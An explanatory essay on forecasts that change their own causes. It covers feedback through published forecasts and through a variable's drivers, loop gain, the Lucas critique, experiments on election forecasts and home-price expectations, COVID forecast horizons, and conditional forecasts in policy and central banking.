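# Forecasting variables that feed back on their own causes

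## What it means for a forecast or a trend to change its own causes

Most forecasting methods assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome. This assumption holds for the weather. When a newspaper prints a forecast of rain in New York, readers may take umbrellas or cancel picnics, but nothing they do changes whether it rains.

In July 2011, contractors closed ten miles of Interstate 405 in Los Angeles for a weekend to demolish half of a bridge. Officials and newspapers forecast gridlock across the region, which they called "Carmageddon". *Carmageddon in Los Angeles* (Taylor and Wachs, 2015) compared traffic during the closure with an average of ordinary summer weekend days. Volumes on the 405 just north and south of the closure fell by more than half, which the closure alone might explain. But traffic also fell on freeways more than fifty miles away, and on many of the streets drivers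 would have used as detours. Most people had cancelled their trips. As the weekend went on and word spread that the roads were clear, some of them started driving again.

Contractors closed the road again the next year to work on the other half of the bridge. The warnings were milder, and drivers responded less. Traffic on nearby streets rose, and by the Sunday volumes were back to normal even though the road was still shut. Motorists in 2012 also remembered 2011, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the warnings. But the two closures were physically very similar, so the closure itself cannot account for the difference.

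### Two routes of feedback

A driver is a cause of the variable that someone wants to forecast. Drilling is a driver of oil output, and contact between people is a driver of infections. Feedback can reach a driver by two routes, which people often confuse.

Feedback can occur when someone publishes a forecast and others act on it in ways that change a driver, as in Los Angeles. It can also occur without a forecast, when the variable affects its own drivers. For example, scarce oil raises the price, the higher price pays for drilling, and drilling brings more oil. A reasonable general test is whether the feedback would still occur if only the forecaster had seen the forecast, as it would with oil.

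The two routes are easy to confuse because both can make a trend bend away from its past path, but they call for different work. A forecaster has to put feedback through the drivers into the model as a loop. If there is feedback through the forecast, the forecaster also has to model how the audience responds, with the published number as an input. An oil trader who keeps a forecast private can usually leave out the audience, but always has to account for drilling.

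Many real cases mix the two:

| Case | Feedback through the forecast | Feedback through the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | A projection of deaths leads governments to close schools and people to stay at home | People who see infections rise avoid contact, and each wave leaves fewer people to infect |
| Oil | Forecasts of shortage encourage investment in wells and substitutes | Scarcity raises the price, which pays for drilling and discourages use |
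| Chips (Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) | Manufacturers plan their products to the forecast dates | Cheaper chips find more uses, and the sales pay for further research |
| AI progress | Forecasts draw in money or prompt regulation | AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors |
| Y2K (the fear that software with two-digit years would fail in 2000) | Warnings led firms and governments to repair their software | Almost none |

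In an epidemic, the effect of a forecast is especially hard to separate from the effect of the outbreak itself. A person may stay home after reading a projection or after a neighbour goes into hospital, and movement records look the same either way.

### The vocabulary

A variable is endogenous if other variables in the model determine it, and exogenous if the forecaster sets it from outside the model. An oil model with a fixed drilling schedule treats drilling as exogenous, so it leaves out the feedback loop between price and drilling. A loop is balancing if it counteracts a change in the variable, as drilling counteracts scarcity, and reinforcing if it enlarges the change.

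A reflexive forecast is one whose publication or use affects whether it comes true. It is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely and self-defeating if it makes it less likely. These labels do not always match the two kinds of loop. Suppose house prices would rise 5% if nobody forecast them, but an analyst publishes a forecast of 6%, buyers respond by rushing in, and prices rise 8%. The feedback is reinforcing, yet the forecast is off by two percentage points instead of one.

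A response function keeps this straight. It is the rule that gives the outcome following from each possible published forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of machine-learning work on predictions that change their own data, write it as

y = R(ŷ)

where ŷ is the published forecast and y is the outcome. For rain, R is flat: every forecast leads to the same weather. For an invented road, suppose the delay will be 60 minutes if nobody publishes anything, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough motorists at home to cut half a minute from the real one. Then R(ŷ) = 60 − 0.5ŷ. A forecaster who publishes the correct private figure of 60 gets a delay of 30. One who publishes 40 gets 40.

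Feedback also complicates calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. If a forecaster correctly gives a set of disasters a 70% chance, and people respond by preventing half of those that would have happened, only 35% happen and the forecaster seems to have exaggerated the risk. Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite effect, because forecasters get credit for outcomes that their forecasts helped to cause.

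### From Morgenstern to Soros

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, made this problem central to his 1928 book on economic forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose*. He worked on it at Harvard, whose Economic Service predicted the business cycle from a set of "ABC curves". Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers* that Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for such regular patterns. *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), a short account of the book, adds that he considered economic samples too small and too mixed to support statistical induction. Better models and longer records might answer both objections, but they would not answer his third, that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure."

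Morgenstern took his illustration from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train and could ride to Dover. Moriarty will expect that, so Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty can expect that too, so perhaps Dover is safe after all. This reasoning has no natural end, and Morgenstern thought that adding more people made the problem worse.

The analogy proves less than Morgenstern wanted, because Moriarty is unusual among audiences in gaining when the forecast is wrong. A farmer who reads a forecast of low wheat prices and plants something else wants a good income, not to embarrass the forecaster. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, calls a reaction "vicious" when its aim is to falsify the prediction. A correct public forecast is then impossible, since the opponent moves second. Harel calls the farmer's reaction "weak" because it is predictable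 and has some other aim. A forecaster may be able to allow for it in advance, as Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued in reply in 1954, using a fixed-point theorem. Harel's remaining category, "strong" reactions, covers responses that nobody could have foreseen, such as an engineer inventing a way to stop an asteroid after an astronomer announces that it will hit the Earth in 100 days. But Harel concedes that inventions upset private forecasts too, so this difficulty is only partly due to publication.

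Morgenstern had stressed forecasts that fail, while the sociologist Robert Merton studied false beliefs that come true because of the behaviour they prompt. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. The prophet can then cite the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

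In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes a process in which someone believes that Y is p, acts on the belief, and thereby makes Y become p. The counterfactual test is whether Y would have turned out differently with a different belief. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the belief for a mere reflection of the facts. Bank runs meet this requirement because depositors do not see that their own withdrawals break the bank, but driving on the left in Britain does not, since motorists know they keep left because everyone else does. The requirement suits Merton's social pathologies but is too narrow for forecasting in general, because chip makers who knowingly work to a published timetable still help make it come true.

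A forecast can change its own causes if people who believe it are able to change one of the drivers, even if the forecast is not about human affairs. Merton believed that this happens only in human affairs, and gave Halley's comet as a contrast because predictions of its return do not alter its orbit. But people had no means of changing the comet's orbit, whereas they can affect the survival of a species. Harel points to the snow leopard, which zoologists some decades ago expected to go extinct soon. Governments and conservation groups acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its endangered list, which Harel credits to their efforts.

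Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had a wider term, the "Oedipus effect", which he named in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) after the king whose family brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, quotes Popper's definition, which includes any influence of "an item of information upon the situation to which the information refers". The term therefore covers predictions that fail as well as those that come true.

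The investor George Soros, once Popper's student, widened the idea again. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) argues that people try both to understand the world (the cognitive function) and to change it to their advantage (the manipulative function), and that when they do both at once, neither function has a fixed starting point. Saying "I love you" may change the listener's feelings, and the reply may change the speaker's, whereas "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks. Soros calls this two-way feedback "reflexivity". It requires participants who think but not a forecast, so it is much broader than a reflexive forecast. It excludes purely physical feedback, such as an epidemic running short of people to infect.

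### What counts as a reflexive prediction

In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers of science tried to define exactly which predictions are reflexive. Roger Buck proposed four conditions in 1963. The prediction's truth must depend on whether it became public. Publicity must have been necessary for people to hold the relevant beliefs. It must be true that people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so. Something about the publicity or its effects must be abnormal or unexpected. The last condition fits practical forecasting poorly, since an official may issue a warning precisely because the reaction is predictable.

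In 1973 George Romanos gave a simpler account, which became standard: a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it is a causal factor in whether it comes true. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, reads this as requiring that publication alone be enough to flip the prediction from false to true or the reverse. Almost nothing in social life meets that standard. Kopec imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If nobody publishes a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten coins favour Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, which prompts 18 people who had not meant to vote to turn out for Jones. Jones then leads by nine and loses only if all ten coins favour Smith. The broadcast has raised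 Jones's chances from about 0.1% to 99.9%, but the prediction is not reflexive on the strict reading, because Smith could still win.

Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event. In a smaller election, three voters, A, B and C, choose between X and Y, each by tossing a fair coin. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, so the analyst predicts that X will win. If the prediction stays private, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is true and 1/4 when it is false. The ratio of these probabilities, three, measures how strongly X's victory supports the theory. If the analyst instead announces the prediction and B responds by voting for X, X is certain to win when the theory is true and wins with probability 1/2 when it is false, so the ratio drops to two. The strict definition does not count this prediction as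 reflexive, so an analyst who relied on it would still use a ratio of three. Kopec also describes patterns of response that raise the ratio to four or lower it to 3/4, in which case X's victory is evidence against the theory.

Kopec's measure, which is based on probability, can also miss a forecast's effect on a quantity. Lowe's example starts from experiments in which a strong version of economic theory predicted that people would contribute nothing to a shared fund. Most groups gave 40 to 60% of their resources, while economics graduate students gave about 20%. Researchers still dispute whether economics training causes such differences or selfish people choose economics, but Lowe imagines that the prediction itself produced the gap. It would then have moved the informed group about 30 percentage points towards zero, yet Kopec's measure would show almost no effect, because a total of exactly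 zero was never a serious possibility. Forecasts of barrels of oil or numbers of infections raise the same problem, because exact figures hardly ever come true. For quantities, it is more useful to ask how far publication moves the outcome, which the response function records.

Harel objects to the whole emphasis on publication. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles will appear in a field's open journals, and publishes the prediction in one of them. The extra article makes the total come out right. Romanos's definition counts this as self-fulfilling, although nobody believed the prediction or acted on it. Harel makes the reaction of agents central instead. A theory is self-defeating, for a given group of people, when:

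1. an earlier prediction from it was true and a later prediction of the same variable was false;
2. the people believed the later prediction;
3. that belief explains their reaction;
4. the reaction was sufficient to make the later prediction false.

The definition of a self-fulfilling theory is the same, with "true" and "false" swapped. As written, it also excludes Kopec's television forecast, because the reaction to the forecast left the outcome partly to chance. But Harel allows that a version in terms of probability is possible.

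Harel's main argument for the new definition is that it uses a comparison over time instead of a guess about what would have happened without publication. For example, an economist's unpublished model might predict wheat prices correctly. The economist then publishes it, growers read that a glut is coming and plant less wheat, and the price rises instead of falling. The model's good record before publication is evidence that the growers' belief, not a bad model, caused the error.

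The sequence of hits and misses is useful evidence, but it does not remove the need for a counterfactual. A drought in the second year would produce the same record. So would growers who had never heard of the model and planted less because last year's price was poor, which is feedback through the drivers rather than through the forecast. The third and fourth conditions distinguish the two kinds of feedback, but applying them requires knowing what the growers would have planted if they had not believed the prediction. Where a warning concerns a single event, as with Y2K, there may be no earlier prediction to compare.

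## Finding the feedback and measuring its strength

A forecaster can find most feedback by drawing a diagram before fitting any model:

1. List the drivers of the variable.
2. For each driver, list what changes it, and keep tracing backwards. If a path reaches the variable itself or its published forecast, there is feedback.
3. Mark each link with a plus if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minuses is balancing. Any other loop is reinforcing.
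4. Estimate the strength and delay of each link.

For home prices in a growing city, part of the result might look like this, with rough guesses for the delays:

| Path | Type | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices lead builders to start more homes, and the extra homes lower prices | Balancing | Two years or more |
| Higher prices let owners borrow more against their homes, and some buy second homes, which raises prices | Reinforcing | Several months |
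| A published forecast of rising prices makes buyers hurry, which raises prices | Reinforcing, if the next forecast follows prices | A few weeks |

The forecast's effect on prices becomes a feedback loop only if the next forecast uses the prices that hurried buyers pay, as it does when someone retrains the model on new data.

Often nobody has measured how strong the links are. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, suggest rating a predictive model low, medium or high on how strongly its predictions change outcomes and on how serious the consequences are. The ratings are subjective, but they help a forecaster decide which links are worth measuring.

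The delay matters because a loop can affect a forecast only if it has time to act. In a six-month forecast of home prices, the forecaster can leave out the building loop, because builders will not finish the homes that today's prices lead them to start in that time. But they will finish homes that they started two years ago, so the forecast still needs the supply of new homes as an exogenous input. In a ten-year forecast, the building loop may matter more than any other. Climate scientists similarly leave ice sheets out of shorter-run estimates, because ice sheets lag behind temperature by centuries, according to Skeptical Science's *Climate Science Glossary*. When people look ahead, though, a loop can act before its physical delay is over. Buyers who expect a glut of new homes may wait, and prices may fall before construction starts.

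### Loop gain

Loop gain is the share of a change in the variable that returns to it after one trip round the loop. It is the product of the strengths of the links. If a 10% rise in the variable raises a driver by 4%, and a 10% rise in the driver raises the variable by 5%, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Now suppose something outside the loop raises the variable by 10. The first trip adds 2, the next adds 0.4, the next 0.08, and so on. If x is the final change and g the gain, x consists of the original 10 plus the share of x that returns:

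x = 10 + gx, so x = 10/(1 − g)

With a gain of 0.2, the final change is 12.5. With a gain of −0.2, it is 8.3. Higher gains make the change larger and also slower to arrive:

| Loop gain | Change after five trips | Final change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 36.9 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 46.9 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 53.0 | 200 |

As the gain nears 1, small errors in estimating it cause large errors in the forecast of the final change. A gain of 0.95 produces twice the final change that a gain of 0.9 does, but after five trips around the loop the difference is only about 13%, so early data may not be precise enough to tell the two gains apart.

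At a gain of 1 or more, the variable keeps growing until some process outside the model stops it. In *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, the earth scientist Gerard Roe (2009) points out that people often wrongly assume all reinforcing feedback runs away like this. (Roe calls the returning share the "feedback factor" rather than the gain, and uses "gain" for the multiplier 1/(1 − g).) Balancing loops can also be unstable if they are strong and slow. With a gain of −1.5 and a delay between rounds, a rise of 10 brings a fall of 15, then a rise of 22.5, and the variable never settles at the 4 that the formula gives.

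When a variable has several loops, their combined effect depends on the sum of their gains, not the sum of their separate effects. In Roe's example, one loop would multiply a change by 1.5 on its own and another would double it. Their gains are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6, so together they multiply the change by six.

The formula also assumes that every link is linear, so a gain measured on a 10% change may be wrong for a doubling. Its result depends on what the forecaster counts as the initial change. Suppose annual data show that a cut in mortgage rates raises home prices by 10% within a year. That 10% already includes much of the borrowing loop's effect, so applying the loop's gain to it would count that effect twice.

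Researchers have estimated a quantity similar to loop gain in financial markets using a Hawkes process, a model in which outside events cause some price changes and each price change can trigger more. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further changes that one change triggers directly. As *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) explains, one outside event leads on average to a total of 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) changes, the same formula as for loop gain. But researchers usually count rises and falls alike when estimating n, so it measures how much trading triggers more trading, not how much a price rise leads to further rises.

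Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to short windows of US trading from 1998 to 2010 and found that n had risen. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud objected that the fit made the influence of each price change fade too quickly. Their estimates for futures on the S&P 500 share index were stable and close to 1, according to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015). *A sparsity test for multivariate Hawkes processes* (2024) reports a lower value, about 0.45, for German electricity futures.

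Estimates near 1 may overstate the feedback. If news makes a market busy for an hour, price changes will cluster even if none of them triggers another, and a model that assumes a steady flow of outside events will attribute the cluster to feedback. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) suggests using timing to separate triggered changes from outside events, since triggered changes follow earlier ones at characteristic delays and outside events don't depend on earlier changes. Forecasters in other fields face the same problem whenever something else makes a variable and its supposed driver rise together.

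### Why a good fit can hide feedback

A model may fit decades of data and still be wrong about feedback, because the strength of a link can depend on what people expect. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, against comparing policies with the large economic models of the time.

Lucas's main example was the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose sellers see the price of their own goods but not prices in general. When all prices rise more than expected, each seller partly mistakes the rise for stronger demand and produces more. Output therefore depends on unexpected inflation. If inflation averages 2% for years, sellers come to expect 2%, and an economist who plots output against inflation will find a stable relation. But if the government tries to exploit it by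 permanently raising inflation to 6%, sellers will come to expect 6% and the extra output will disappear.

Such shifts can be large. Lucas also considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon will buy now rather than wait. In Lucas's calculation, a credit that firms expect to be brief has about seven times the effect of one they expect to be permanent. If credits last a year on average and come after gaps of about five years, the ratio is still about 4.5.

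Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well over the next few quarters. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, which let them follow a shifting relation without knowing why it shifted. Good short-term forecasts are therefore no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas thought forecasters could predict the response to a policy if it followed a stable rule that the public understood, but not the response to a series of unannounced decisions. His critique does not establish how much any particular relation will shift, and Keynesian economists disputed whether it explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

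A good fit can hide feedback through the forecast in the same way. Suppose a lender gives each loan applicant a debt score and predicts that the applicant's default risk, in percent, is four times the score. Applicants who score 10 get a prediction of 40%, and 40% of them do default. But the lender also charges riskier applicants more interest, which can make them more likely to default. The 40% might therefore come entirely from the debt, half from the debt and half from the prediction, or entirely from the prediction. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, but if the lender changed the prediction to 30%, the default rate would be 40%, 35% or 30%, respectively.

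### Measuring the effect of a forecast

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that if a fixed rule turns the inputs into the forecast, and nothing further is known about how the inputs affect the outcome, no amount of data can separate the effect of the forecast from that of the inputs. To separate them, the forecast must vary while the inputs stay the same, or jump while the inputs change smoothly.

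The simplest way to measure the feedback is to randomise. The lender could add random noise to its predictions and compare applicants who have the same score but got different predictions. This only measures the effect of predictions within the range the noise covers. It also means randomly varying the interest people are charged, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation prevents this. Hospitals could withhold predictions about some patients and use those patients as a comparison group, but Fybish and Susnjak warn that this raises serious ethical questions.

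Accidents can also supply variation. A college may predict a student's grades from a test score, and luck on the day moves the score and the prediction without changing the student's ability. Forecasters' mistakes can do the same. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight, a US forecasting site, misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, point out that the Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, then moved above 50% and US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This suggests that traders followed the forecast, though some may have misread the same counts.

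When a forecast comes in categories, the thresholds between them can be used to measure feedback. If the lender labels everyone above 40% "high risk", applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% are nearly identical but get different labels. A jump in defaults at the threshold is then the effect of the label. Without further assumptions, the result holds only for applicants near the threshold.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add a purely statistical method, which works when the forecasting rule is more complex than the direct relation between inputs and outcome. If the direct relation is linear and the forecast is a curved function of the inputs, a matching curve in the outcomes must be an effect of the forecast. But the forecaster has to know the shape of the direct relation in advance, which is difficult in social forecasting.

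All of these methods need a dated record of each published forecast and its inputs, but many datasets contain only the inputs and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise changing forecasts in small steps even when the records are good, because estimates become less reliable the further a new forecast is from those already tried.

A single public forecast, such as a national projection of infections, has no comparison group. Researchers can instead choose at random who sees a forecast and measure how those people respond.

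### Election forecasts and turnout

Polls traditionally report vote shares, but sites such as FiveThirtyEight publish each candidate's chance of winning, which can be high even when the lead in votes is small. Westwood and colleagues tested whether these probabilities discourage voting by making an election seem decided.

In the first experiment, 4,151 people saw a projection for an invented Senate race. People who read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. People who instead read the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, expected a landslide, with the candidate getting 64.6% of the vote on average.

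In an experiment, 1,171 people played a five-round voting game. Each player started with $15, could pay $1 to vote for their team, and gained or lost $2 depending on whether the team won. Before deciding, players saw randomly chosen figures for their team's vote share and chance of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance of winning shown was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away. The vote share shown had no detectable effect.

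In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99% chance of becoming president, but she lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%. An effect as large as the one in the game could have mattered if it mainly affected Democrats. But the players had no sense of civic duty to their team and no campaign urging them to vote, so the size of the effect may be different in a real election.

Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, objected that people in the survey were underconfident, not overconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, could not find evidence for this in the paper, but Silver was right about how people judged the chance of winning. People who read that the candidate had an 87% chance put it at only 69.9%, though they overestimated the margin. The survey supports the claim about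 turnout only if voters respond mainly to the margin, and Silver complained that the survey had not tested this. His objection doesn't apply to the game, because it measured voting directly.

Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, also found that people misread chances as large margins. But across four of their studies, with a total of 854 people, showing chances instead of margins had no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13). In the survey for *Projecting Confidence*, 93% of people said they would vote, and one of the paper's authors replied that stated intentions are therefore a poor test. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to settle anything, but remained sceptical that such a small intervention could have a large effect. Urminsky's better argument is that forecasts given as chances mislead people least in close races, where a few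 missing votes are most likely to change the result.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had come out, and a study of a change in the voting rules found that this reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. In US field experiments, calls telling people that polls showed a close race raised turnout among those reached, but postcards had no detectable effect. In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed 1,327 people real forecasts for governors' races during the 2022 US midterms, and participants' intentions to take part rose slightly. This is weak evidence against the game because the study measured intentions rather than votes. Still, a response function for turnout, as in Herbert Simon's model of a published election forecast, should allow for effects in either direction.

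### Home-price forecasts and spending

Some experiments on economic forecasts have measured behaviour outside the laboratory. *Home Price Expectations and Spending* (Chopra, Roth and Wohlfart, 2025) reports a November 2019 survey of about 2,500 US households that already scanned their purchases for a market research company. Half saw one expert's genuine forecast that home prices would rise 6% a year over the next ten years, and half saw another expert's genuine forecast of 1.5% a year.

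The households that saw the high forecast then expected growth of 6.1% a year, against 4.7% for the others. A gap of 4.5 percentage points between the forecasts had moved expectations by 1.4 points, about a third as much, and the difference persisted four weeks later. Over the next three months, renters who had seen the high forecast spent 7.1% less than those who had seen the low one. Chopra and colleagues attribute this mainly to renters expecting higher rents and a more expensive first home. Homeowners did not change their spending, perhaps because they expected both to gain wealth and to pay more for their next home.

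These estimates cover two links on a loop diagram, from the forecast to expectations and from expectations to spending. They do not measure the effect of the forecast on home prices, which depends on whether people buy or sell. In a further experiment, higher expected prices did not significantly change whether or when people planned to buy or sell, though renters planned to buy somewhat larger homes. Since every household saw a forecast, the experiment measured the effect of seeing a higher forecast rather than a lower one.

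Bottan and Perez-Truglia, in *Betting on the House*, ran an experiment closer to the real market. They mailed randomised information on price trends to 57,910 people who had put their homes up for sale, and used administrative records to follow what the sellers did. But each letter reached only one seller, and most potential buyers received nothing. A forecast on the evening news reaches buyers and sellers at once, and they respond to each other as well as to the forecast.

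## Choosing between a single forecast and forecasts under stated conditions

A forecaster who expects people to respond has to decide what to forecast. Suppose infections are rising and a hospital asks how many patients to expect. The forecaster can:

- predict the number of patients, allowing for whatever officials and the public will probably do
- give one number for each response, such as 900 patients if schools stay open and 500 if they close
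- predict only the next week or so, before any response can affect the number of patients

A single forecast is the easiest to plan with, but to produce it, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, perhaps from an epidemic model that includes their response. Conditional forecasts, one for each stated action or state of a causal factor, only require knowing what each response would do. A short-range forecast requires neither, but it may come too late to be much use.

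### How far ahead a forecast can escape the response

In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) collected weekly forecasts from 13 teams in autumn 2020, while both countries were tightening restrictions. The teams forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, but the researchers evaluated mainly the forecasts for the first two weeks, when restrictions not yet announced would make little difference.

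Restrictions take time to affect case counts, because people who are already infected still have to fall ill and get tested. They take even longer to affect death counts. The four-week limit was originally for deaths, and the organisers extended it to cases in the summer, when restrictions hardly changed. By autumn they had concluded that case forecasts more than 12 days ahead depended too much on unknown future restrictions, and they removed these forecasts from the default view of their public dashboard.

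The results fit this reasoning. For deaths, several models beat a baseline that repeated the previous week's number, even three or four weeks ahead. For cases, almost none clearly beat it beyond one or two weeks. Many models predicted that cases in Germany would keep rising in early November, when they levelled off, probably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules. The delay may not fully explain the difference, since German deaths also rose fairly steadily, which made the baseline easy to beat.

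Forecasts for Austria in *Estimation of exogenous drivers to predict COVID-19 pandemic* had a similar limit. They assumed that the current trend in the epidemic's drivers would continue. A forecast from mid-October matched the reported cases for two weeks, until the government imposed a light lockdown. A later forecast was accurate for about two and a half weeks, until the government lifted a hard lockdown.

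The safe horizon depends on the fastest response that could matter. Some variables have no safe horizon. For example, depositors who read that a bank will fail can withdraw all its cash the same day. Even when a safe horizon exists, it may be too short for the decision. For a hospital, for example, twelve days is long enough to postpone operations but not to train nurses.

Forecasters who go past the safe horizon without modelling the response are making a conditional forecast, even if they don't label it as one. Bracher and colleagues note that most of the models did not account for future changes in policy, so their later numbers were projections conditional on restrictions staying the same.

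### A case where no single forecast is correct

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which a conditional forecast works and a single forecast cannot. Officials impose distancing only if the published chance of many cases exceeds one half. Cases are always few with distancing and many without it.

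If the forecaster publishes 80%, officials impose distancing and the true chance falls to zero, but if the forecast is 30%, they do nothing and the true chance is 100%. Every other number above or below 50% fails in the same way, as does 50% itself, so no single forecast is correct. The problem is caused by the sudden jump in the response. When people respond gradually, as the motorists on the invented road did, a correct forecast can exist.

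The forecaster can instead publish two probabilities of many cases, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. If officials choose whichever action has the lower probability, they impose distancing and there are few cases. Both probabilities are correct, and would be even if officials ignored them or tossed a coin, because the forecast can affect whether officials impose distancing but not what distancing does.

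Boeken and colleagues use the term "forecast-invariance" to mean that, once the condition is known, the chance of the outcome is the same whatever the forecaster published. They prove that a forecaster who knows which variables affect which, but not how, can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if any effect the forecast has on the outcome comes through the stated condition.

Conditional forecasts can be hard to check because the stated condition may never occur. If officials impose distancing, nobody sees what would have happened without it. A forecaster who wrongly published 60% for "no distancing" would have prompted the same decision and ended up with the same record as one who published the correct figure. This makes it hard to design scoring rules for conditional forecasts.

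### When the forecast also acts by another path

Now suppose the public reads the forecast too. If the published chance of many cases without a distancing order is above one half, people stay at home, and there are few cases even if officials do nothing. If it is one half or lower, people go out as usual, and without an order there are many cases. No published chance for "no order" is correct, which is the same problem the single forecast had.

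A second path does not always have this effect. If only a few people stay at home, or if they respond gradually, a correct number may still exist. But the forecaster can no longer be sure that one exists without knowing how strongly people respond.

One solution is to choose a condition that covers both official orders and voluntary caution, such as "many cases if contact between people stays at its present level." But officials can only issue orders, not set the level of contact, so they also need an estimate of how much an order would reduce it. In general, the closer the condition is to the outcome, the less feedback affects the forecast's accuracy, but the less the forecast helps anyone decide. For example, "many patients if many people are infected" is nearly always correct but doesn't help officials choose what to do.

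### "If A happens" and "if we do A"

A conditional forecast can also mislead when the condition and the outcome share a cause. This can happen in prediction markets on policies, where traders bet on an outcome under each of two policies and the market cancels the bets on whichever policy the government does not adopt. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use the prices in these markets to choose policies.

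Suppose there is an even chance of a recession next year. Unemployment will be 8% in a recession and 5% otherwise, and a stimulus would lower either figure by one percentage point. The government sees early tax data that traders do not, so it passes a stimulus in 90% of recessions but in only 10% of other years. Traders who know these facts will expect the following:

| Condition | Chance of recession | Expected unemployment |
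|---|---|---|
| The stimulus passes | 90% | 6.7% |
| The stimulus does not pass | 10% | 5.3% |

The stimulus seems to raise unemployment by 1.4 points, although it lowers it by one point. Traders are right to price it this way, because the stimulus passing would be evidence of a recession. But a government deciding whether to pass the stimulus needs to know its effect on unemployment, which the price doesn't isolate.

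The shared cause also breaks forecast-invariance. Suppose the prices confuse the government and it starts choosing by coin toss. Its choice then no longer depends on the economy, so the correct figures become 5.5% with the stimulus and 6.5% without it. The forecast has changed what people can infer about the outcome from the condition. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the condition and the outcome have no hidden common cause.

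If the government published its tax data, traders could take them into account and would learn little else from the stimulus. The government could also promise to decide a small share of cases by lottery and let only the bets on those cases stand. Traders would then have to price the effect of the policy itself, but the government would sometimes have to adopt a policy it thought was wrong. A forecaster with a causal model can avoid the lottery by changing the policy in the model and leaving the risk of recession alone, but the forecast is only as good as the model.

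### Central-bank forecasts on an assumed interest-rate path

A central bank's inflation forecast can affect inflation, because inflation depends partly on the interest rate and the bank sets the rate partly in response to its forecast. Past data are a poor guide to the effect of a rate rise, because banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together.

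Many central banks deal with the circularity by assuming a path for the interest rate. Some have assumed the rate will stay where it is. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank use the path that financial markets expect. Norway's and Sweden's central banks instead publish the path they expect to follow, so their forecasts include their own response.

A forecast that assumes a certain path can be a reason not to follow that path. In November 2022, the Bank of England had just raised its rate to 3%, and markets expected a peak of about 5.25%. The Bank forecast that inflation would eventually fall well below its 2% target if the rate followed the path markets expected. Most members of its rate-setting committee therefore thought the rate would peak lower than that. The inflation figure was a forecast of what would happen on the market path, not a plain prediction of inflation.

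The rate did reach 5.25% the following August, about as high as the forecast assumed, yet inflation was about 2.5% at the end of 2024. Most of the error must therefore have come from something other than the rate assumption.

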